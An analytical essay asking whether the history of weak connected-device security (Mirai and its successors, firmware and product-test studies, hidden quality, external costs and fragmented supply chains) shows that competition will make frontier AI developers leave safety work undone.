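# Connected-device security as evidence about AI races

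## Connected devices, security debt and the argument from them to AI

A connected device is a consumer product with software and a network connection, such as a camera, home router or smart plug. ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), a European baseline standard, also covers baby monitors, door locks, smoke detectors and wearable health trackers. Engineers call these products the Internet of Things, or IoT. For years, many manufacturers sold them with passwords that anyone could look up, software that nobody updated and no address for reporting flaws. Criminals took over large numbers of these devices.

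That history may be relevant to AI. AI companies compete to release more capable models, and one worry is that no company thinks it can spare the time for safety work. Device makers look like an earlier case of the same problem. If haste explains the poor security of cameras and routers, it may also make AI models less safe, and the rules that improved the devices may be worth copying. The comparison is much less useful if the poor security had some other cause.

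### The device, its owner and its makers

Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device. A patch repairs a flaw in software, and a camera or router usually receives it as a new version of the firmware. Some devices download patches automatically. Others require the owner to find a file on the manufacturer's website and install it manually, which few owners do, and some cannot be patched at all. The ETSI standard, as reproduced by StrictDoc, requires manufacturers to publish the support period, the time for which they promise security updates.

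A default password is a factory login that every unit of a product shares. Anyone who reads it in one camera's manual can log in to all the others whose owners never changed it, and a program can try the same login at millions of internet addresses. An attacker who takes over devices this way has a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Operators commonly use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, in which they send a website or network so much traffic that legitimate users cannot get through. According to *Understanding Denial-of-Service Attacks*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, using many devices increases the traffic and makes its true source harder for the victim to find. Mirai, the best-known device botnet, broke in with a list of only 62 common factory usernames and passwords, according to a 2016 CISA alert. An infected camera keeps filming,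 so its owner often notices nothing.

It is hard to say whose job it is to prevent this. In *Security Risks of Embedded Systems*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) traced a home router along its supply chain. A chip company sells a cheap processor at a slim margin, bundled with software that is typically a version of Linux and some drivers. A manufacturer whose name the buyer never sees builds the router around that chip. The brand on the box may add a user interface and check that everything works. Then all of them move on to the next model. Some of the drivers come only as machine code, without the source code a programmer would need to fix them, and the buyer rarely knows that the router needs fixing. Schneier concluded that no company in the chain had the incentive, the expertise or even the ability to patch the product after sale. Readers replied under the essay that their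 own Cisco and Netgear equipment already installed updates by itself, so his conclusion was a little too strong, but it fits the cheap end of the market well.

### What security debt is

The programmer Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared shipping first-draft code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds development, he wrote, as long as the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Until then, the team pays interest in extra effort on every later change. Software engineers now call this technical debt. In the standard definition, its effects stay inside the system, mostly as code that is harder to maintain and extend, so the extra work falls on roughly the same people who took on the debt.

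Martinez, Quintano and colleagues (2021), in *Security Debt*, reviewed 22 publications and concluded that a team incurs security debt when it uses limited solutions, intentionally or not, to reach the security that a system needs in operation. The interest on this debt is accumulating risk instead of extra maintenance work, and it comes due mainly when someone exploits the weakness. Geer and Wysopal (2013), in *Security Debt*, note that accidents set off ordinary bugs while enemies set off vulnerabilities, so the debtor should imagine that a hostile party holds the debt and will demand repayment at the worst possible moment. An earlier Veracode post, *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011), describes an interest rate that depends on things the developers do not control, such as how much attackers want to get in.

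The debt metaphor fails in one respect that is important for devices. A borrower normally pays the interest, but Geer and Wysopal observed that software licences disclaim all fault and that courts have tended to accept this, so the supplier pays almost none. When a botnet of cameras knocks a website offline, the website's owner bears the loss.

The meaning of "security debt" also varies. Veracode's *Security Debt in Government Software* counts only flaws that have stayed unresolved for more than a year. This definition is convenient for a company that scans code, and it yields large numbers. *Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025) cites a Veracode estimate that 42% of applications and 71% of organisations carry such debt. But the definition excludes a default password on a camera that went on sale today. For a comparison with AI, the most useful definition is known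 or foreseeable security work that a company leaves undone when it ships, with consequences that come later and often fall on someone else. The work must be at least foreseeable because more time before release would probably not have removed a flaw that nobody could have anticipated, so competition can't be blamed for it.

Suppose a small company wants its new camera in the shops for Christmas. In October the picture is good and the app works, but the update system is unfinished. The company ships anyway and plans to deal with security in January. Arm's *High Price to Pay for Prioritizing Time to Market over Security*, a blog post from the British chip designer, describes nearly the same situation as a typical management decision, with a January firmware update to fix everything. In this example, however, the company needs the unfinished update system to deliver that fix, and by January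 the cameras are already in people's homes without it.

The example also helps to separate security debt from its neighbours.

- A single flaw is one mistake, say in the code that reads the camera's settings. It becomes a vulnerability, in the terms of a Carnegie Mellon presentation, *Software Vulnerabilities, Defects, and Design Flaws* (2017), when an attacker can both reach it and exploit it. A company with a working updater can fix it within days. Without one, every flaw that anyone finds later is close to permanent.
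- Ordinary technical debt would be a tangle of duplicated code in the camera's app. It slows the company's own programmers and need not endanger anyone else.
- Negligence is a verdict on conduct: the company took less care than it owed to others. Debt describes the state of the product. A company that postpones a low-risk item, tells its customers and finishes the work in three weeks has carried debt without being negligent.

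### Deployment pressure, races and three kinds of failure

Only part of the pressure to meet the Christmas deadline comes from competition. Deployment pressure is the expected loss of sales, users or standing from releasing later than a rival. Suppose the camera company would lose 40,000 sales by missing December. If 25,000 of those customers wanted a present and would have bought another kind of gift instead, those losses come from missing the holiday, and a monopolist would have suffered them too. The deployment pressure is the loss of the other 15,000 customers, who would have bought a competitor's camera.

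A race also requires that one company's haste make caution a greater disadvantage for the others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explain how this happens in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI. Coming first is worth more than coming second, and safety work uses time or money that could have gone into speed. If one company cuts its safety work, its expected place improves and its rivals' expected places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut safety work too. The race needs no finish line, since companies can compete indefinitely to stay ahead. The argument depends on an advantage to being first, and Askell and her co-authors concede that there may be none, because latecomers can borrow the leader's research and watch what customers want. They offer the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast.

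"Cutting corners" under such pressure can mean erosion, neglect or debt. Erosion means safety practice has declined, as when the camera company used to spend six weeks testing for break-ins and now spends two. Neglect means the practice never existed, and nobody at the company has ever been responsible for it. Debt means the company has postponed work that it knew about or should have foreseen. Neglect and debt often occur together. Unlike them, erosion can only be established by comparing two dates, because bad practice at one date doesn't show that practice used to be better.

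This limits what the devices can show about AI. The supply chain Schneier describes mostly shows neglect, since the router makers had no patching teams to shrink. The leading AI companies do have safety staff, tests and published rules, and much of the worry is that competition will weaken them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's rules under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The line permits such weakening, but evidence that it had happened would be a case in which OpenAI lowered a requirement and released a model that the earlier version would have held back.

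### Frontier AI and how companies release it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots and coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks, adds safeguards and decides whether to release it. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release, and a system card, which reports a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. Some of it is becoming a legal requirement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency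 in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Frontier models usually run on computers that the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet, so the developer can alter or withdraw a model after release. The exception is open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them.

### The argument and what would test it

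The argument from devices to AI has four premises.

1. Connected devices carried widespread security debt.
2. Competition to ship was a main cause of that debt.
3. Frontier AI shares the conditions that let competition have this effect.
4. The remedies that worked did so by changing those conditions.

The conclusion drawn from connected devices is that competition to release frontier AI will tend to leave safety work undone, and that remedies like those for device security will help.

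This is an argument from one industry to another, so even if every premise is true, it makes the conclusion more likely but does not prove it. Parts of the argument can also hold if others fail. If competition turns out to have mattered little, the devices may still be a warning about products whose quality buyers cannot see and whose failures hurt strangers, but not about races. If the remedies worked for some unrelated reason, the explanation of what went wrong still holds, but the case for applying similar remedies to AI does not.

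Tests of products across the market are better evidence that security debt was widespread than botnets are, because a botnet of several hundred thousand cameras could in principle come from one careless manufacturer. Schneier mentions a small test of this kind, in which a researcher broke into half of thirty home routers, including popular brands. The premise would be doubtful if larger surveys traced most of the weak devices to a few companies, or if a competent engineer at the time could not have foreseen the weaknesses.

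The claim about competition is the hardest to establish because it concerns what the same companies would have done with less of it. The most direct evidence would be internal records showing that a team dropped a known fix to release before a rival, or a comparison of similar makers in more and less crowded markets. Interviews are easier to get but harder to interpret. Boufaied and her co-authors spoke to 22 software practitioners in ten countries and found that some put delivery speed ahead of security while others consistently prioritized security. In the earlier research they reviewed, deadlines were one of several recurring causes of security debt, but the most commonly cited cause was lack of security awareness, which extra time alone would do little to fix.

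The kind of competition also matters. The chip and router makers in Schneier's account competed on price and features, and a company that skimps on security because its margins are thin would do so even without a deadline. Competition can even improve security. Microsoft, Apple and Google earn enough from their software to pay for large security teams, and Schneier notes in *Security and the Internet of Things* that they compete partly on security.

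Whether frontier AI shares the relevant conditions depends partly on whether customers can judge a model's safety before they rely on it, who bears the harm when it fails, and how much a few months' lead is worth. Developers can fix a hosted model after release, which already weakens the comparison with connected cameras. Developers' conduct is also evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads on its Astra models paused until they met stricter security requirements, because it had determined that the models might have a critical level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Under a simple race account, a company in close competition would not do this. However, OpenAI said it would release the model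 eventually, and if this was the first such case, such delays had been rare under earlier competition.

If devices became more secure after a law or a label came in, the remedy may not be the cause, since chips with better built-in security might have become cheap in the same years. Comparing countries that adopted a rule with countries that did not would help, unless manufacturers sold the improved model everywhere. It also matters how a rule worked. Askell and her co-authors ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their best explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. A ban on default passwords might work similarly, since no maker could then get to market a week before its rivals by shipping with one. If the improvement came instead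 from internet providers blocking hijacked cameras, the makers' incentives would not have changed.

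## What went wrong in connected devices, from Mirai to 2026

The first premise is that connected devices carried widespread security debt, and Mirai is the usual evidence for it. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 account by the internet-scanning company Censys, the botnet grew out of the business of running Minecraft servers. Two men had founded a firm that sold server owners protection from denial-of-service attacks. They launched such attacks themselves and then offered to stop them, and in 2016 they and a third man built Mirai for this scheme. All three later pleaded guilty to computer crimes.

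### How Mirai spread and whom it hit

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed the botnet for seven months. Their main instrument was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that ordinary computers have no reason to contact. Most of the traffic that arrives there comes from programs that scan the internet for targets. Mirai's scans were easy to recognise because its programmers put the target's address in a field that normally holds a random number. The researchers recorded 116 billion packets with this pattern, compared with the 86 or so they would have expected by chance.

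Internet providers often give a home connection a new address, so the 55 million addresses that sent scanning traffic far outnumbered the infected devices. To estimate the number of devices, the researchers instead counted those that were scanning at the start of each hour. They also set up decoys to collect copies of the malware, and ran a program that posed as an infected device to receive the operators' attack commands.

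A device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses until it found one that offered a remote login, then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If one worked, the operators' server installed Mirai on the new device, which began scanning too. Mirai started spreading on 1 August 2016 and infected 11,000 devices in ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. By September the botnet had settled at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices.

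Mirai briefly peaked at 600,000 infected devices at the end of November 2016. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* attributes all 600,000 infections to factory logins. But *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a paper he co-wrote, shows that the number jumped after one operator added an attack on a flaw in home routers, and fell again within weeks. Factory logins alone therefore account for 200,000 to 300,000 infections at any one time, which is still a lot for such a crude method.

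Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the kind or maker of the device in only 31.5% of the responses they collected from infected addresses. Among those, the makers with the most infected devices were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. Dahua, which makes cameras and video recorders, alone accounted for 36% of the responses over one common protocol, and D-Link for 38% over another. But the researchers traced the passwords in the malware to 84 different devices or vendors. Mirai is therefore good evidence that large, familiar brands sold badly protected products, though it is hard to tell from it how many companies did so.

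The victims had little to do with any of these companies. In September 2016 Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times as much as the average attack on his site. On 21 October it hit Dyn, a company that helps translate website names into internet addresses, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. The researchers think the attacker's real target was gaming services, because the same commands also targeted Sony's PlayStation network. Mirai attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, most often, with 616 attacks. According to Bursztein, the man behind them later confessed that a rival Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000.

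Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims. Half of the victims were in the United States, while more than 40% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. The owners of the devices and the victims of the attacks often lived on different continents.

Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September 2016, after which anyone could run a copy. Researchers eventually found 33 control networks that shared no infrastructure, and some operators attacked each other's servers. The published code contained 46 passwords, while the samples researchers collected contained 371. One operator added an exploit for a router flaw and knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline while trying to infect their routers. Deutsche Telekom could repair the damage quickly because its routers could update themselves, but many of the other infected devices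 had no practical way to receive a patch.

Device makers could have prevented all of this without much foresight. In 2012, four years before Mirai, the Carna botnet had used factory logins to take control of 420,000 devices, and the BASHLITE botnet had also used this method before Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute Mirai's success mainly to the absence of precautions that had become standard on desktop computers after the worms of the early 2000s. A maker that shipped a camera with a shared password in 2015 had skipped work it should have known was necessary, so the default passwords count as security debt.

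### Firmware scans and product tests

The Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL), a non-profit, examined products whether or not attackers had used them. It analysed 4,956 firmware versions, released from 2003 to 2019, for 1,294 products from 22 companies. Schneier's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* summarised the results. CITL checked for hardening rather than individual flaws. Hardening means the protections that a programmer can switch on when turning source code into a program. A stack guard, for instance, halts a program when data overflows the memory reserved for it. Address space layout randomisation loads the program at a different place in memory each time, so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Common programming tools have offered such protections since about 2005.

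No company showed a positive trend over the whole period. On average, updates were more likely to remove hardening than to add it. CITL's 2019 conference talk *Ground Truth* had already reported this pattern in an earlier set of firmware from 18 companies. It also reported that no major company applied the most basic protections uniformly.

In covering the study, the security news site Decipher wrote that the companies were going backward, while TechRadar wrote that firmware security had not improved. Both can be true if updates strip protections from an existing router and the next model starts again at roughly the old level. Individual products then get worse while the market as a whole stays about the same. Even without a decision to cut costs, a programmer can accidentally remove a protection by forgetting one setting when building an update on a new computer.

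In Computerworld's *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds* (2019), CITL's chief scientist Sarah Zatko said that hardening was very easy and that companies were "just not bothering". She may have underestimated the work of testing a hardened program on a cheap chip. But if she is roughly right, hardening is a better measure of a company's attention to security than of the time it had.

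The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE (2022) examined the firmware of home routers and found hardening about as common as it had been in 2020. It also compared each router's version of the Linux kernel, the core of its operating system, with lists of published flaws. Every router had at least one potential vulnerability rated high in severity, and most had at least one rated critical. Because the comparison was automatic, some of these flaws may not be exploitable on a particular router. One clear improvement was that the firmware contained far fewer hard-coded credentials, which are logins written into the software itself. This weakness is close to the one Mirai used, and it has had the worst publicity.

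*Time Will Tell* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, 2026) uses a European consumer association's laboratory tests of 428 cameras, printers and smart speakers from 23 makers. The tests consist of 213 yes-or-no questions, such as whether each unit has its own default password, and the association converts the answers into a score out of 10. Camera scores showed no trend between 2016 and 2024, and printer scores fell between 2014 and 2023. Speaker scores also showed no trend, but one would have been hard to detect with only 13 speakers. Three of the 23 makers improved, twelve stayed level, and eight went up and down.

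Nine of the fourteen camera makers started with high scores and kept them, averaging 8.3, so a flat score doesn't always mean poor security. The association picks popular models, and the researchers left out makers with fewer than three of them, so the cheap, obscure brands that Schneier worried about are largely missing from the sample. Some weaknesses also became rarer. Four camera makers stopped leaving unnecessary network ports open on later models, and five stopped letting anyone with physical access to the camera reset its password. Anna Maria Mandalari likewise found in device tests that makers had improved on open ports but lagged on encryption and data handling.

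The scores stayed level, but the features behind them changed a lot. Two of the fourteen camera makers offered automatic updates on every model, and two offered them on none, as far as the laboratories could tell. The other ten offered them on only some models. Only two of those ten had clearly gone from lacking the feature to having it, and at the other eight it came and went. Four of the six printer makers could encrypt the connection to a printer's settings page but left encryption off by default on most of their printers, and the other two left it off on all of them.

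A company that has built automatic updates once can presumably build them again, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for these reversals. Vetrivel and colleagues suspect that the features depend on which supplier's software a model uses, or which internal team developed it, because no policy covers the whole company. They also reviewed earlier research with more favorable findings. In a pilot study, five of six vendors released patches on time, and a larger study of 104 vendors had similar results.

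Patches help only while the maker keeps issuing them, and buyers usually cannot find out how long that will be. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, looked for the support periods of 184 products for *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). They chose products in 64 categories, from routers to breast pumps, using magazine and consumer-group lists and searches for the year's top products. They spent up to three minutes on each product's web page and up to three more on Google. They found no support period on 163 of the pages (88.6%), and the Google search failed for 124 products. Both methods failed for 120 products. Some of the answers they did find were wrong. For example, one maker's page listed "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had stopped in 2021.

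The survey measured what companies tell buyers, and a company may patch a product for ten years without announcing it. Thirty of the products with no update information on the product page had it elsewhere on the maker's website. But a company that had planned and budgeted for several years of updates would have an obvious reason to advertise them, so the silence suggests that many companies had no such plan. The sample probably also makes the industry look better than it is, since it came from lists of recommended and tested products.

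### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Ten years after Mirai, attackers still target the same kinds of device. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported figures from the security company Zscaler for September 2025 to August 2026. Routers and cameras drew more than 93% of the attacks on specific devices, and Mirai made up 92.9% of the distinct malware files. The figures cover only Zscaler's customers, many of them manufacturers and technology firms, so the proportions in people's homes may differ.

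The oldest flaw attackers tried was a 13-year-old one in a Linksys router. Others, in D-Link products and in a software kit from the chip company Realtek, were about ten years old. Zscaler's researchers thought the attempts on Linksys routers were probably scans for any equipment that might still be vulnerable. Trying an old flaw takes almost no effort, so the attempts do not show that many such routers remain.

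Scans of what is online are better evidence. In July 2026 Censys found more than 500,000 machines that reported running Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. More than 82,000 of them were connected to cameras. The total has been falling gradually. Boa often gets into products through the software kits that chip companies supply, and the companies that build those products may not know it is there. A camera designed in 2015 with such a kit would have gone on sale with a web server that was already ten years out of date.

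In other cases, a patch exists but never reaches the device. Geller (2026), in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic*, reported that known flaws with available patches were by far the biggest risk to connected devices. Owners who ignore update notices are partly responsible for this, but makers are responsible for selling devices that cannot update themselves.

The largest attacks have become much larger. Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, first appeared in 2024. Cloudflare (2025), which shields websites from denial-of-service attacks, estimated that Aisuru had infected one to four million devices. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* lists Totolink and Linksys routers, Zyxel firewalls, video recorders and cameras among them. In November 2025 Aisuru and an offshoot, Kimwolf, produced an attack of 31.4 terabits per second (The Hacker News, 2026). It lasted 35 seconds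 and was about fifty times as large as the 2016 attack on Krebs. The combined botnet consisted mostly of infected Android TV devices, according to CyberInsider.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and other botnets. Only 9% of Aisuru's reported servers stayed active, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the operation. Censys took these counts from a public database that depends on volunteers' reports, so the size of the rebound is uncertain. Nokia researchers who took part in the operation said that Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets. They estimated that the number of devices active in attacks each day rose from about one million to eight or nine million.

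Cloudflare (2026) stopped 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first half of the year, 805 of them in the second quarter, just after the takedown. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare (2026) suggested that the takedown may have been the reason. The takedown could have taken several months to have an effect, but the rise just after it makes this explanation less convincing.

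Such numbers are a poor guide to how well companies secure their products. An infected device on a fast connection sends far more traffic than one on a slow connection, even if both have the same flaw. In the first half of 2026 attackers also relied more on reflection, in which they send forged requests to other people's servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. The size of a reflected attack depends heavily on those servers. Censys also notes that Aisuru's operators keep looking for new firmware flaws. Some of these flaws may have been unforeseeable, in which case they would not count as security debt.

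### Neglect, debt or erosion

The premise holds because the weaknesses appeared across too many makers to be blamed on a handful of careless companies, and most of the remedies were old and well known when the products shipped. The main exception is the group of camera makers that scored well throughout. Their record suggests that a company could sell popular cameras for years and still take reasonable care.

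The state of the products fits the definition of debt, and the harm falls mostly on strangers such as Dyn's customers. The evidence about the companies' conduct fits neglect better than erosion. CITL's data go back to 2003 and show no earlier, better standard from which any company declined. Features also vanish from one camera and return on the next, which looks more like a failure to keep track than a deliberate cutback.

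Security may have eroded in a few cases. Printer scores fell, fewer cameras had automatic security updates in 2022 than in 2017, and two camera makers that used to encrypt personal information in their apps stopped doing so on later models. These changes left owners worse off, but they don't establish that the companies were spending less on security, because a maker can lose a feature by switching to another supplier's software.

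This makes the devices a weak precedent for erosion at AI companies, but it does not rule out competition as a cause of the devices' poor security. If camera companies rushed from their first model onward, their security practices would have been poor from the start and stayed poor, producing much the same long flat series.

Better records could separate these possibilities, but almost all the available figures measure attacks or flaws, and few measure safety effort. The number of attacks depends on how many devices are online and how many criminals are interested in them, so it can rise even as makers become more careful. The number of known flaws depends on how hard people look for them. Hardening is one of the few direct signs of a company's own work. Another is whether the company publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report flaws. Researchers count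 how many companies do so each year. To show that safety effort eroded, one would want to know how many people a printer maker employed on security in 2014 and in 2023, how many weeks they tested each model, and which known faults their managers accepted at launch, none of which researchers can learn by buying a printer and testing it.

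## Causes of weak device security that need no race

Connected-device security has stayed poor for a long time. Companies rushing from the start could explain this, but the same record could arise in a market where no one hurried. Three other common explanations are that buyers can't tell how secure a device is, that the harm falls on third parties, and that the companies that build the device lack the skill to secure it and leave the job to each other. Any of these could lead a company to make an insecure camera even if it had no competitors.

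### Buyers cannot see what they are paying for

Hidden quality is a property of a product that buyers cannot judge before buying and often cannot judge afterwards. *The Market for "Lemons"*, by the economist George Akerlof (1970), uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality affects a market. *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services*, a 2019 study by McFadden, Wood and colleagues for the non-profit Internet Society, gives a simplified version. A town has 50 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 50 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons stay on sale and the price falls to $1,000.

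Unlike the owner of a used car, a camera maker chooses the quality of what it sells. Suppose an insecure camera costs £20 to make and a secure one £22. Buyers would pay up to £30 for a camera they knew to be insecure and up to £35 for one they knew to be secure. Adding security would be profitable if buyers could tell the cameras apart, since it costs £2 and is worth £5 to them, but the boxes look alike. If buyers think that half of all cameras are secure, they will pay up to £32.50 for any of them. At that price, a maker earns £12.50 on each insecure camera and £10.50 on each secure one.

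Makers earn £2 more per camera by leaving the security out, whatever share of cameras buyers think is secure. If buyers think that share is *s*, they will pay 30 + 5*s* pounds. An insecure camera then earns its maker 10 + 5*s*, and a secure one earns 8 + 5*s*. Once buyers expect makers to leave the security out, they pay £30 and makers earn £10 per camera. If buyers could tell which cameras were secure, makers could sell secure ones at £35 and earn £13 on each.

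*Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an assessment of a planned law by the UK government department DCMS, gave buyers' lack of information as the reason to intervene in the device market. It reported that when the consumer group Which? checked 253 products, only four came with clear information about how long security updates would last. Technical claims on the box don't help buyers much either. ZigBee, a common standard for connecting smart-home devices, uses strong encryption, but McFadden and colleagues note that attackers have still taken control of ZigBee-certified products.

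Default passwords, however, are fairly easy to find. In another study that DCMS cites, researchers found by reading manuals that at least 4.7% of 270 devices had one. Any buyer could have read the same manuals, but in a 2020 survey for the department, only one in five consumers checked their devices for default passwords. Even a weakness that buyers can easily find may therefore have little effect on sales.

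The lemons argument also assumes that buyers would pay for security if they could see it. *Rethinking the cybersecurity of consumer Internet of Things (IoT)*, a master's thesis (Ng, 2019), cites a survey in which consumers expected security but were unwilling to pay extra for it. Ng suspects that most people haven't had a bad experience that would make them worry. In a worldwide survey, only 6% of internet users said that someone had hacked one of their devices in the second half of 2017. If buyers would pay only £1 more for a secure camera that costs £2 more to make, manufacturers have no financial reason to make it, even if buyers can see that it is secure.

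### Strangers bear the loss

An external cost is harm from a product that falls on people other than its buyer and seller. Schneier argues that the market could not fix the cameras and video recorders behind the 2016 attacks because "neither the buyer nor the seller cares". The owner's device was cheap and still works, and the owner does not know any of the victims. The seller now sells newer models, and its customers cared only about price and features. Schneier compares the insecurity to invisible pollution.

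Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what an attack costs the owners of the infected devices. They infected several devices with a contained copy of Mirai and measured the extra electricity and internet traffic. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the site that Mirai had attacked in September 2016, reported the resulting estimate for that attack. The attacker had paid a few hundred dollars to use about 24,000 infected devices, and the estimated cost to the devices' owners was about $324,000, or $13.50 per device.

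Even $13.50 is probably too high. Most of the estimate is for internet traffic, since the extra electricity was almost negligible, and most home customers don't pay for traffic by volume. The researchers told KrebsOnSecurity that the cost might never appear on an owner's bill, although internet providers might eventually pass it on through higher fees.

The costs on the defending side were much larger. Akamai, which had protected the site for free, stopped when the attack began to affect its paying customers, and later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. Even $2 million would be about $83 for each of the 24,000 devices. Dyn reportedly lost around 8% of its customers after the later attack on it, according to McFadden and colleagues.

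Now suppose that a buyer knows exactly how secure each camera is, and that one in ten insecure cameras ends up in an attack like the one on Krebs. At 2018 exchange rates $13.50 was about £10, so the buyer's expected loss from an insecure camera is about £1. A buyer who considers only this loss will not pay £2 to avoid it. The victim's expected loss is about £6 per camera, so the security would be worth having overall, but the victim has no say in the purchase. Better information would not change the buyer's decision in this case, because the buyer already knows how secure the camera is.

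External costs can't be the whole explanation, because insecure devices also harm their owners. A burglar can open a hacked smart lock, and a hacked camera can film the family that bought it. If external costs were the only problem, makers would neglect only the weaknesses that hurt strangers, but product tests also found poor encryption and careless handling of owners' data.

### Everyone assumes that someone else did it

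Munro (2018), in *WHY is consumer IoT insecure?*, thinks both of these arguments are often too generous in assuming that the maker could build a secure device and has decided not to. Munro, a security tester, had spent four years talking to device brands, hardware manufacturers and their suppliers. By far the most common explanation he heard was that they did not know about security or thought someone else was dealing with it. Many had previously sold ordinary, unconnected products. To secure a connected kettle, a kettle company needs people who understand hardware, firmware, radio links, phone apps and web services.

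Munro gives no count of these conversations, and he presumably met many of the companies because their products had problems. But such a misunderstanding is easy to imagine. Suppose a chip company includes a factory login in its software kit so that engineers can test the chip. The factory that designs the camera leaves the login in place in case the brand needs it for repairs, but the brand has never heard of it. All three have done their own job, and nobody has saved money by leaving the login there. An extra month before launch would not have helped, because nobody would have spent it looking for the login.

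Supply chains like this are common. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study of device makers for the UK government, found that one Chinese company, Havit, offered design and manufacturing services to more than 35 others, including Polaroid, Lidl and Aldi. A flaw in such a manufacturer's firmware could end up in products sold under dozens of brand names. Boa, the abandoned web server that Censys tracked, spread in a similar way.

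Lack of skill can also persist after a company learns about a problem. Ng describes a talking doll from Genesis, a Hong Kong start-up, that any phone within about ten metres could connect to without a password. In January 2015 a British security consultancy reported this and showed that it could edit the doll's stored answers to make it swear. Within months Genesis announced a fix, which encrypted the answers but left the key in the same phone app, where an attacker could find it. In November 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that strangers could still talk and listen through the doll. Genesis had had nearly two years to fix the problem and had received plenty of bad publicity, so a rush to launch does not explain the failed repair, although indifference might.

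### What people in the industry report

For *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things rather than fundamental security*, Chen and Urquhart (2021) interviewed 13 experts between August and December 2019 about what stops companies from making secure smart-home products. The answers fit several explanations. A lawyer pointed out that a company can sell an insecure product for a year or two before anyone realises it is in a botnet. A technology manager and the head of a law firm said that companies treat security as an afterthought. The manager added that legal and technical staff often cannot understand each other. A chief technology officer thought the real expense was supporting a product for its whole life rather than making it.

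Some interviewees also described time pressure. A policy adviser said that engineers struggle to persuade managers to delay a product, and the return on their investment, because of a risk that may not appear for five or ten years. A government researcher said that start-ups faced a lot of competing security guidance, and that taking a long time to choose between the documents could decide whether they succeeded or failed. Chen and Urquhart conclude that the top priority for many small companies is to survive in a competitive market by releasing products quickly and cheaply. This is the closest the study comes to describing a race, but none of the published quotations is about a company releasing a particular product early to beat a rival.

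The sample is small, and only four of the 13 interviewees worked in industry. The others came from civil society, government and a law firm, although all of them had worked in or with an organisation that developed devices. Chen and Urquhart recruited them through their own contacts and then through the interviewees' contacts. Chen and Urquhart did not try to measure how much each cause mattered, so the interviews are better evidence that these problems exist than that any one of them is the main problem.

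For the UK government's study, contractors tried to survey 394 manufacturers between January and March 2024, shortly before a device security law took effect. They had hoped for as many as 150 interviews and got 33. Many companies publish no way to reach the right person, and others seemed afraid to admit that they did not yet comply. Sixteen of the 33 had their headquarters in Britain and only two in Asia, although Chinese companies made a quarter of the products the researchers had listed. Those that answered were keen to talk, and a survey designed to take 15 minutes took between 30 and 70, so the least interested companies are probably missing from the sample.

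The law requires makers to avoid shared or guessable passwords, give the public a way to report flaws, and state a support period. According to DSIT, makers and industry representatives generally found these requirements technically straightforward, except for the support period. One maker said it might not be able to guarantee support from its own suppliers for a fixed time, a difficulty one would expect in a divided supply chain.

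Of the 31 makers who answered this question, 25 expected extra costs. Much of this was for legal advice, outside testing and paperwork, and some makers also worried about unsold stock that would not comply. Sixteen expected to train staff, and seven to hire more. These costs come from having to prove that a product meets a new law, so they are not a good measure of what it would have cost to design the product securely.

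If unique passwords are straightforward, then neither lack of technical ability nor lack of time is a good explanation for shared ones, at least among the companies that answered. Cost is more plausible. McFadden and colleagues note that giving every unit its own password makes production more expensive. Ignorance is also possible, since a company that had never thought about passwords would still find the change easy once a law required it. But ignorance became less plausible after 2018, when the UK published a voluntary code with much the same measures. By 2021 only three makers had publicly pledged to follow it, according to DCMS.

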